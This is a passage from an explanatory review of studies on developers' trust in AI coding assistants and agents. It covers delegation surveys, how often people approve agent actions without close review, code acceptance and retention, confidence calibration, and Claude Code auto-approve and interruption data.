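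Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, did measure trust and past use together, though not among developers. They asked 289 US adults to rate, on a five-step scale, how much of various tasks, such as booking travel or managing money, they would want an AI system to do. Each extra point of trust in the agent went with 0.47 points more delegation. Among people who trusted the agent equally, those who had already used AI for the same task wanted to delegate 0.16 points more. If past use mattered only because it builds trust, holding trust constant should have removed most of that difference. Some of it may remain because a single question measures trust imperfectly, or because people who like to delegate had already tried AI for the task. How often people used language models in general made no detectable difference once the other factors were controlled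 for, so experience using AI for the particular task seems to matter more than general use.

### Keeping a task without distrusting the tool

Trust was by far the strongest influence that Wheeler and colleagues report, but at equal levels of trust, people who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling still wanted less of it. Developers at Microsoft made similar points about programming. One did not want AI to turn a finished design into code because "I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems". Another, writing about reviewing colleagues' code, said that approving a change "puts my name on it". Both could hold these objections even if they believed that the tool would do excellent work.

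The 2025 paper shows this more clearly because it covers both how much developers used AI and how open they were to its support. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 860 developers and found that they were less open to AI support on tasks they identified with, yet used AI more on those tasks. Some used it to learn or explore ideas but did the work themselves. When developers felt accountable for a task, they were more open to AI support and more likely to use it, often to check their work. In the later analysis of the same survey, accountability was associated with less willingness to let AI produce the work. So developers may consult AI a great deal on tasks they are accountable for but delegate little. A researcher would therefore judge them more trusting if trust were measured by use rather than by delegation.

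Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, draw the same distinction between use and delegation. They define delegation as a decision, made before any use, to transfer the rights and responsibilities for a task. They surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft, interviewed 15 of them, and identified three groups of influences on that decision: identity, accountability, and personal and social pressures, such as whether a team stigmatizes work done with AI. If a manager keeps a task because colleagues would disapprove, the decision reflects the colleagues' attitudes.

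According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company's engineers tend to delegate work to Claude, its AI model, when the work is easy to check, when a mistake would do little harm, or when the work bores them. Only the first two reasons have much to do with whether the output will be good enough. One engineer said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes a similar division among developers, who let agents run repetitive or structured work in the background and kept the parts that needed their attention.

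Distrust still matters. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of US workers in many occupations, 45.0 percent of those who voiced concerns about AI agents said they did not trust the agents' accuracy, capability or reliability. Fear of job loss came second at 23.0 percent, and the absence of human qualities third at 16.3 percent. One programmer in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) would use AI to set up a new project "without any thought" but refused to use it for debugging, which they did "not trust AI to do".

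Developers can also hold specific opinions about where agents do well. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 99 developers with at least three years of professional experience and counted how many called agents suitable or unsuitable for each task mentioned.

| Task | Called agents suitable | Called agents unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
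| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level plans, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Work with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |

Most of these look like judgements of performance, and developers who act on them would be relying on agents selectively, but they are still only opinions. Huang and colleagues collected the answers between August and October 2025 from people active in AI-related software projects. A developer who formed a low opinion of agents on complex tasks that autumn, and has avoided giving them any since, may now be avoiding agents for tasks they can do well.

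*Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), which predates coding agents, allows for such a mixture of motives. It lists four factors in whether people delegate a task to AI: their trust in the AI, their motivation for doing the task, the task's difficulty and its risk.

### What developers report granting

People may accept an arrangement in principle and work differently in practice. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about the agents they were already using. The developers were recruited in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them every day.

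Even these users sometimes worked without an agent. Fifty-nine percent did so when it was faster or easier to do the task themselves, 51 percent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38 percent when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the work itself. A developer who trusted the agent completely could still want to practise a skill, or find it faster or easier to do a small task themselves.

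Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave the agent when they delegated each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They gave high autonomy (4 or 5) most often for testing (53 percent) and documentation (51 percent), and least often for planning (34 percent) and for security and compliance (39 percent). Ratings varied widely within each activity. For testing, 12 percent kept the agent under close supervision, and for planning, 13 percent let it work independently.

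Wu and colleagues measured these two kinds of difference with a model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's general leaning + activity's general leaning + remainder

Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variance, and differences between activities explained 2.1 percent. Neither explained the remaining 70.3 percent. The first share is about 13 times the second, but this exaggerates the contrast because variance is based on squared distances. In standard deviations, developers differed from one another about 3.6 times as much as activities did.

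The 2.1 percent covers only the differences between activities that developers share on average, so individual developers may still give the task a lot of weight when they decide how much freedom to give an agent. Suppose one developer gives an agent 5 for testing and 1 for planning, while another gives it 1 for testing and 5 for planning. Each developer averages 3, and so does each activity. The model would put all of the variation in the remainder, although each person's ratings depend entirely on the task. Because each respondent rated each activity only once, the model can't separate such personal choices from careless answers or unmeasured influences. Wu and colleagues say the remainder may include all three.

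The activities are also broad categories. "Testing" can mean testing a weekend experiment or a payment system. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a coding agent that adapts to how much oversight its user wants, draws on a survey in which developers wanted the level of control to vary. The same developer might want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews. In production software for businesses, developers usually delegated small tasks that an agent could finish in about a minute or less, while one developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on prototype work. If the work in both cases was fixing bugs, a list of activities would not show this difference.

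The share for developers should also be interpreted with care. Some of it could come from people who choose high numbers on any scale, and some could reflect sensible caution, since developers who build production systems, as Ronacher does, have reason to allow less autonomy in every activity. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience also play a role, and that tools may encourage this by setting permissions for a whole session or project at once.

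Still, the Microsoft survey supports the finding that people have strong general leanings, although its question was different. Its measured predictors, which included area of work and experience with AI tools, accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding each developer's general leaning raised this to 49 percent, so most of the difference between developers in how much autonomy they accepted came from something other than experience.

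### Freer agents and lighter checks

Most developers keep formal control over what agents do. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 percent blocked them from making system changes without approval. Wu and colleagues similarly found that 63 percent required approval or warnings before risky actions. But 64 percent of their respondents said they often approved actions without close review for at least one of seven types, such as running destructive commands or changing production settings. The share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

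Developers could partly make up for light checks on agents' actions by reading the finished code carefully, but those who read it carefully were not clearly more likely to check actions closely, or less. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference is small and uncertain (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so careful reviewers could be considerably more careful about actions too, or no more careful than the others. Reading the code afterwards also can't replace checking the action, since a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

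One habit that did carry over was inspecting diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what has changed. Developers who did this less often approved actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who granted more autonomy did not compensate with closer checks or more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in each of the 11 activities with how often developers approved each of the seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review, with weak to moderate correlations (0.16 to 0.43). They found no link between autonomy and safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, in any of 110 pairs.

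Some of this connection may be a matter of definition, as it was with use and trust in Berlin, because giving an agent more autonomy partly means checking it less. But definition can't explain all of it. Autonomy in documentation and research had no detectable link with how people approved actions, while autonomy in planning, architecture and security work was linked to lighter review of all seven types of action. If developers were relaxing their checks only where little could go wrong, the pattern should be closer to the opposite.

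Respondents who knew about failures were not more cautious either. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents and how they had been recruited. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among those who knew of an incident (confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

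The result suggests that exposure to failures does not by itself make people check more closely, but it does not establish that awareness makes them careless. Developers who approve freely may have more mishaps to know about. They may also have concluded that such incidents are rare, or work in places where more can go wrong. Hearing about somebody else's leaked password is also very different from the quick feedback on one's own decisions that Kahneman and Klein think sound judgement needs.

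Workload is a more ordinary explanation for light checking. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was somewhat higher among people who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, and among those who felt pressure to keep up with colleagues. This fits the Microsoft finding that developers give up more of the final say on demanding work. In both cases, people may rely on the tool more because checking takes too much time or effort.

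These figures are all self-reported and come from one point in time. People may misremember how closely they look, and a survey of current users leaves out anyone who has given up on agents. An experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts shows more directly what people approve. Wu and colleagues did not ask about lists of actions that developers had approved in advance. They rightly do not treat every unread approval as a mistake, since reading a test command for the hundredth time would waste attention. Developers might also be putting their attention elsewhere, since 57 percent said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. However, they step in mostly because the agent has misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a poor approach (54 percent). Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

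The innocent explanation is least convincing for the 65 respondents who work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than the other respondents did. Their employers may have other protections that make this reasonable. The survey did not record whether the approved actions did any damage, so it can't show whether the approvals were reasonable.

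### What would make developers grant more autonomy

The survey also included an open question about what would make developers willing to give their agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues sorted the 175 usable answers into four groups, and an answer could belong to more than one.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers | What it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents, which get the work right and check it | 66% | how seldom something goes wrong |
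| Observable agents, which show what they do and why | 35% | how easily a person can check |
| Bounded agents, with limits on what they can reach or change | 34% | how much harm a mistake can do |
| Reversible actions, which a person can undo | 19% | how much of the harm lasts |

Fifty-nine percent of the answers mentioned at least one of the last three. These answers about autonomy differed from the developers' general wishes for improvement. Ninety of the developers also answered a separate question about the one thing they would fix or add. Limits on the agent came up in 32 percent of their answers about autonomy but only 12 percent of their answers about improvements, and observability came up in 28 percent and 14 percent. Reliability came up about equally often in both. Part of the gap may arise because the second question allowed only one wish.

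A simple calculation shows why the last three conditions matter even if the agent's work gets no better. Let *q* be the chance that an action goes wrong, *L* the harm if nobody notices in time, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always catches the fault, it is worth making when

*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent gets one action in a hundred wrong, each mistake takes 20 hours to fix, and checking an action takes five minutes. Skipping the check then adds 12 minutes of repair work on average, so the developer should check. Now suppose the agent can undo its changes, which cuts the repair to one hour. Skipping the check then adds only 36 seconds on average, so the developer should approve without reading. The developer would approve more actions unread, and be right to, even though the agent is no more reliable and their opinion of it may not have changed.

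The same calculation has a different result when the harm is irreversible. For example, restoring an earlier version of the code does not make a leaked password secret again. Among the respondents, 21 percent often let agents read sensitive files without close review.

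## Accepted suggestions, code that is kept, and trust over months of use

Before coding agents became common, most AI coding tools offered completions, short pieces of code that a developer could accept with a key press or ignore by typing on. Code editors can log each acceptance, so the acceptance rate became an early behavioural proxy for trust. Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024) used it at Google in *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*. Developers accepted suggestions more often when they were familiar with AI suggestions, when they knew the programming language well and when the suggestion was better, and less often when the suggestion was long or in a test file.

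The effect of familiarity is consistent with earned trust, and the effect of quality suggests that developers could to some extent tell good suggestions from bad. Neither effect shows that familiarity improved this ability, because an overall acceptance rate counts good and faulty suggestions together.

The main studies of accepted and retained code used tools that predate the improved models of November 2025. Their percentages describe completion and chat tools, while today's agents may change many files before the developer looks at anything.

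### Accepting a suggestion and keeping it

Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development*, surveyed 29 developers and then observed 10. The developers often changed their minds about suggestions and kept only 52 percent of the original ones. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, developers initially accepted 82 percent of the 142 suggestions.

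The 52 percent could be a share of all suggestions or only of accepted ones, and the summary is inconsistent about which. If it is a share of all 142 suggestions, as the wording of Sabouri and colleagues implies, developers accepted about 116 and kept about 74, giving up a little over a third of what they had accepted. If it is a share of the accepted suggestions, they kept about 60 and gave up nearly half. In both cases, the acceptance rate is much higher than the share of suggested code that satisfied them. With only ten developers, one or two unusual ones could have changed either figure considerably.

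Developers most often judged suggestions by whether they could understand them and whether they looked correct. According to OwnYourAI, correctness came first when developers defined trustworthy code, but comprehensibility came first when they judged a real suggestion. This makes sense because a developer can see within seconds whether code is readable but may have to run it to find out whether it works. Relying on readability is useful only to the extent that readable code tends to be correct, and a tool that writes clear code with subtle mistakes would easily pass this check.

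The summary also describes why developers reversed their decisions. In six cases they had misjudged whether the code was correct, and in seven the code was correct but made changes they didn't want. In 13 cases they had accepted code without evaluating it, and 8 of those suggestions later needed correction. The other 5 may well have counted as kept code, although nobody had evaluated them before accepting them.

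According to a vendor's account of a small study, participants trusted the tool more after good experiences but no less after bad ones, which they attributed to the tool's limitations. If people generally reacted this way, trust would rise with use regardless of the tool's error rate. Given the limited evidence, this is better treated as a possibility to look for in other studies.

### Code worth editing, and code nobody corrected

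A developer may be right to accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers often saw suggestions as drafts. They had the AI write something first to get started in the code, then worked out the design from there. If writing a function takes ten minutes and repairing a draft takes four, accepting the draft is warranted even if the developer keeps few of its lines.

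Developers in that study were also more likely to accept suggestions when a task seemed either very familiar or very unfamiliar. Someone who knows a task well can check a suggestion quickly, but someone who doesn't know it at all may accept one because they have nothing better to start from. Both acceptances look the same in the logs, although only the first developer can judge the code.

Developers can be satisfied with an AI tool even when they discard much of its code. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at a technology company, starting in May 2025. Many kept between 25 and 50 percent of their AI-generated code, yet 88 percent of respondents felt that AI made them more productive.

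Acceptance also depends on which suggestions the tool shows. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) mentions a proposal that tools withhold low-confidence suggestions to avoid disrupting people's work. This would probably raise a tool's acceptance rate even if its users judged code exactly as before. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) questions whether an acceptance rate measures trust at all, because factors other than trust influence acceptance.

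Retention reflects developers' judgment of the code better than acceptance does, because they have had longer to find faults. Retention rates vary between studies. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which developers later deleted 18 percent of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7 percent. That leaves about three quarters more or less intact, a larger share than Sabouri and colleagues observed. These rates depend on the tasks, how much editing counts as a change, and how long the researchers track the code.

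Developers can also delete good code because the plan has changed, or keep bad code because they haven't noticed its faults. The obvious danger is that they keep insecure code. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure. People who are confident in their code have little reason to delete it, so retention could be high where faults are hardest to see.

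### Tuning a model's confidence to what developers keep

Editors could make judging easier by marking the suggestions most likely to be good. A language model writes code in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) investigated whether these probabilities could show which suggestions are likely to be good in JetBrains' integrated development environments (IDEs), which are editors with tools for running and debugging code. They studied the calibration of the model itself. If a model is well calibrated, the suggestions it gives 80 percent confidence have an average outcome of 80 percent.

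They defined the model's confidence in a suggestion of *k* tokens as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

confidence = (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

For the outcome, they measured how similar the suggestion was to the code that the developer ended up with. Let *d* be the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Then

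similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer text)

Platt scaling, a standard method, adjusts a model's confidence scores with an S-shaped curve, fitted so that the adjusted scores predict outcomes as well as possible. Koohestani and colleagues built a calibration dataset of 20,039 completion examples in Java, Python and Kotlin, and analysed more than 24 million real interactions from over 750,000 devices across six months. On average, a general curve did not make the confidence scores more reliable. Curves fitted to individual users or projects could improve reliability modestly, mainly for the most active users, who supplied enough data to fit them.

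The limited information in the confidence score is part of the difficulty. A model may give a line low probability because there are several good ways to write it, and may give high probability to a mistake. Platt scaling can correct a model that is generally too confident, but it adjusts scores along a rising curve, which leaves the suggestions in the same order. It can't separate a good suggestion from a bad one with the same score, so it can't provide what Lee and See call resolution.

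Even a perfect prediction of what developers keep would differ from a prediction of what is correct. Suppose the right line of code is 40 characters long, and the tool's version is identical except that it has "<" where "<=" belongs. The suggestion scores 1 − 1/40, or 0.975, if the developer spots the error and adds the missing character, and 1 if the developer misses it. The faulty line scores very well either way, while a correct suggestion can score badly because somebody rewrote it to match the team's style.

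Fitting the curve to one person could make this worse. Ben accepts nine in ten changes whether they are good or faulty, so his curve would predict that he will keep nearly everything. That prediction would be accurate but useless as a warning about faulty code, because it would be based on his own habits, and he could mistake it for evidence about the code.

Koohestani and colleagues say they use behaviour as a stand-in for quality, and they note that earlier research had more success calibrating confidence against whether code passed its tests. They also asked 153 professional developers how an editor should display reliability, and the developers clearly preferred colours to numbers. A green mark based on retention would mean that developers tend to keep similar code, but many would probably take it to mean that the code is right.

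### Two years of logs beside a survey

We can learn little about how people change by counting suggestions. To study change, Sergeyuk and colleagues used logs of about 152 million events from 800 devices, recorded from October 2022 to October 2024. Half the devices belonged to people who had used JetBrains AI Assistant, a completion and chat tool, every month from April to October 2024, and the other half to people who had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who had used AI for coding, 28 of them for more than a year, and interviewed five.

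The table sets the monthly trends in the logs beside the survey's closest questions.

| Action in the logs | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month | Survey question | Said it rose | Said it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | Productivity | 82% | 3% |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 | Code quality | 48% | 10% |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | Editing one's own code | 44% | 7% |
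| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | Use of outside code | 37% | 19% |
| Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 | Switching between tasks | 26% | 21% |

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI users' work changed more than developers perceive, since most reported gains in productivity but little change elsewhere. The contrast is real for switching between tasks but weaker for editing, where far more people reported an increase than a decrease, as the logs would suggest. The survey respondents were also a separate group from the people in the logs, so nobody could compare one developer's account with the same developer's record. (Controlled trials are better suited to finding out whether people who feel faster are faster.)

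The rise in deletions is the result most relevant to trust. For every 100-character increase in monthly typing, deletions rose by about 17 among AI users and about 10 among non-users. AI users may have been rejecting more of what the tool wrote, which would be a sign of vigilance. They may equally have been accepting more poor code and cleaning it up later, or revising their own work more. The logs don't record who or what wrote the deleted text.

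Debugging is ambiguous too. Sergeyuk and colleagues treat it as an indicator of quality because more debugging may mean more defects, but careful developers also debug code that turns out to be fine. The logs don't directly measure whether the finished code worked, so they can't show whether developers were right to rely on the tools.

The choice of devices limits what can be learned from the logs about experience. According to JetBrains Research (2026), the researchers required seven consecutive months of use because they wanted users who had made the assistant part of their work. Anyone who tried it and gave up before October 2024 is missing from the group of users. The trends cover 24 months, but the requirement covers only the last seven. The non-users may also have used ChatGPT or another company's assistant throughout.

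In the survey, 61 percent said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they first adopted them, and 15 percent said it had shrunk. Growing reliance did not always mean less checking. One regular user, who turned to AI immediately when stuck on naming or documentation, was "more paranoid" about code that AI had written and checked it three times. Two of the five people interviewed had stopped using AI tools. One had lost too much time to writing prompts, and the other preferred to answer for their own work rather than convince themselves that somebody else's was correct. Anthropic's usage records for its agent Claude Code can be used to study experience with a newer kind of tool, though people who stop using a tool, as these two did, tend to drop out of any logs.

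### Six months in the same people's words

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people in both. The 95 gained six months of experience with no detectable change in how often they used AI. This separates length of experience from frequency of use, which the Berlin survey's usage index combined.

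Vella and Blincoe did not ask for a trust rating, but trust came up often in the written answers, rising for some respondents and falling for others. One engineer recalled having used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. A third, writing in the first round, had already been caught out by a template that was completely wrong. All three may have been adjusting sensibly to what they had seen, but confirming that would require examining the code they received.

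The engineers' ratings give a little evidence that people don't stop checking. Engineers rated the time they spent on six tasks on a five-point scale, and Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average rating for designing, writing and refactoring from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 among 88 matched engineers, a statistically significant shift towards checking. However, the rating for each task did not change significantly by itself, and people may spend longer checking because there is more code to check, while giving each line less attention.

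The share of engineers who ranked maintainability as their main concern also rose, from 3 to 19 percent, while the share who put quality first fell from 44 to 36 percent. Among matched participants, maintainability was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly. This would fit with experience eventually teaching people about faults that appear later, since code that is hard to maintain may look fine on the day it is written. But the engineers were also using different tools by then. Eighty-two percent had changed their combination of assistants, and the average number per person had risen from 1.9 to 2.9.

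Opinions of productivity hardly changed. In both rounds, 84 percent said that AI had made them more productive, and 77 percent of the matched engineers gave the same rating both times. Trust and perceived usefulness evidently do not always change together. In *Dear Diary*, a randomised trial with a three-week diary study at a large software company, regular use led developers to see AI tools as more useful and enjoyable but did not change how trustworthy they considered AI-generated code.

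Forty percent of Vella and Blincoe's first group did not return for the second round. Those who stayed did not differ significantly from those who left in gender, experience level, role, programming language, company size or country. None of these measures opinion of AI, so disappointed engineers could still have been more likely to drop out. Vella and Blincoe also excluded four people from the second round because they were not using AI assistants then. Some of the four may never have started, but any who had quit would have been especially informative about how experience affects trust.

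### Students after an hour and after ten days

Shah and colleagues at UC San Diego measured trust more directly, in 71 advanced computer science students in spring 2025. Half had never used GitHub Copilot, which offers code completions and chat. The students answered a trust questionnaire before and after an 80-minute class, and again after spending ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. In the class, the instructor explained how such tools work, demonstrated right and wrong output, and gave the students a small task.

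Shah and colleagues chose not to use acceptance rates, because they wanted to measure trust as an attitude and because programmers often get code from the chat window, where acceptance is harder to define. The table shows the average agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement about Copilot | Before class | After class | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
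| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next time because I understand it | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure that it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average, but only three of the changes between consecutive surveys were statistically significant. After the class, students felt better able to predict Copilot's behavior and preferred it more. After the project, they thought more highly of its output. Agreement with the two statements that mention trust did not rise significantly at either stage, and students remained reluctant to believe output they were unsure about.

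When asked directly, 49 percent of students said that their trust had risen during the class and 17 percent that it had fallen. After the project, 39 percent reported a rise and 37 percent a fall. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen in the class, 17 reported a further rise after the project and 14 a fall. First impressions from a short demonstration evidently did not reliably predict what the students would think after real work.

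The students' reasons suggest that they were responding to results. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57 percent mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54 percent mentioned incorrect code. Over a third of all students wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some parts by hand. One student could not get it to find the right file even after giving it the entire code base. Unlike Sabouri's participants, who reportedly treated failures as irrelevant, these students took them into account.

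The study did not measure the quality of the code that Copilot gave each student, so it is unknown whether they reacted by the right amount. Students' ratings of how well they could predict Copilot rose from 2.59 to 3.83. The researchers could have tested this ability by asking students to forecast which tasks Copilot would get right, but they did not, so the rise could be real insight or the kind of confidence that Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on. The instructor's approval of the tool may also have raised the scores, and the analysis covers only students who completed all three surveys. UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust* reports that the researchers planned to repeat the study with 200 students.

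Previous experience with Copilot made no detectable difference to how students' trust changed. After the project, trust had risen for 39 percent of students who had used Copilot before and 40 percent of those who had not. Most of the experienced students had used it only for small coding tasks, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of long-term use.

Evidence on professional experience is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which students in an advanced course trusted AI tools less than students in an earlier course did, and they note that early-career developers in the Google study accepted more suggestions than senior ones. But developers in the same study also accepted more when they knew the programming language well. Seniority may make people warier in general, while knowing a language lets them recognise good code quickly. An acceptance rate combines both effects.

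Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026) measured the performance of 27 novice programmers using Copilot. They could not show that people who trusted the tool more beforehand complied with it more. But those who complied more performed better, and those who performed better trusted it more afterwards. In this group, trust seems to have followed success, as it should if people are learning from results. But success at a whole task teaches people little about which suggestions to trust. If most of the suggestions were good, a novice who accepted all of them without reading would also have done well and come away trusting the tool more.

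## Usage records of Claude users as they gain experience

Logs from code completion record whether a developer accepted a suggestion. Logs from a coding agent can also record whether the developer chose to approve each action and whether they interrupted the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines both behaviors in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Experienced users turned off permission prompts more often than newcomers, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still supervising the agent, in a different way.

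### More auto-approve and more interruptions

The study counts experience in sessions, for people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran roughly 20 percent of them on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

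A newcomer who approves every action in advance seldom needs to interrupt the agent, since they can refuse at the prompt. Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and that they may have "more honed instincts" about when to do so. If that is right, experience improves calibration, because users would be saving their attention for when it is needed.

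The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns pass without intervening. Most of those turns may have gone well, so the figure is not by itself a sign of neglect.

Could the move to auto-approve produce the rise in interruptions by itself? Let *m* be the interruption rate when a user approves each action and *u* the rate on auto-approve, and suppose that neither changes with experience. If both kinds of session contain equally many turns, then

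0.8*m* + 0.2*u* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*u* = 9%

The solution is *m* = 1% and *u* = 21%, so users on auto-approve would have to interrupt about one turn in five, and everyone else one in a hundred. A gap that wide seems unlikely. More likely, experienced users also interrupt more often within the same mode, either because they watch more closely or because their work needs more correction.

Users' reasons for interrupting give some support to the monitoring explanation. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user had already received enough help (7 percent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed the requirements (5 percent). Some of these interruptions caught mistakes, but a change in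 requirements is not evidence of vigilance. The percentages also don't show whether experienced users interrupted for better reasons than newcomers.

### Other explanations for the same records

Apart from greater trust, the most obvious reason for developers to switch off approval prompts is convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the original settings asked for approval of every file change and command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that reviewing each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. A developer who starts running three agents at once has a good reason to switch off the prompts, even if their opinion of the agent has not changed.

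For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people examined an agent's actions depended on their trust in it and on the possible consequences, but also on time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

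Convenience can't be the only explanation, though. If experienced users had mainly wanted to step away from the screen, their interruption rate should have fallen. It didn't, so many of them must have stayed nearby. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, which gives little reason to think that experienced users made up for the missing prompts by checking more carefully.

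Harder tasks could explain why experienced users interrupt more often. Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote, and its records show that people interrupt more often as the goal becomes more complex. Suppose 10 percent of a newcomer's turns go wrong and they interrupt half of those. If the same person later takes on work in which 18 percent of turns go wrong, and still interrupts half, their interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent even though they are no better at noticing trouble. An interruption rate has the same weakness as an acceptance rate, since judging it requires knowing how many turns should have been interrupted.

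Some of the rise in auto-approve may reflect developers learning how to change the settings. Claude Code turned approval prompts on for every new user, so even a developer who wanted to work without them from the first day had to find out how to turn them off. Anthropic acknowledges this but still says the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust".

The increase may also reflect which users reach 750 sessions. The study appeared on 18 February 2026, five months after the earliest of these users signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five or more a day. Such unusually heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. The newcomers' figure includes both such people and those who tried Claude Code a few times and gave up. As in the Berlin survey, sceptics quitting could produce the increase even if nobody changed a setting. Following the same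 accounts from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the increase comes from people changing their habits.

Experienced users were also working with better models on average. Nearly all 750th sessions fell late in the study period, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while first sessions were spread across all five months. Relying more on a better agent is sensible, but as with Ana's rising acceptance rate, it does not require any improvement in judgement.

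Together, the records are more consistent with active monitoring than with a general loss of interest. They don't show that monitoring improved with experience, because nobody compared the turns users interrupted with the ones they let through.

### Do users grant too little autonomy?

Among its own employees, Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Well-calibrated users would behave this way, stepping in less as the agent got better.

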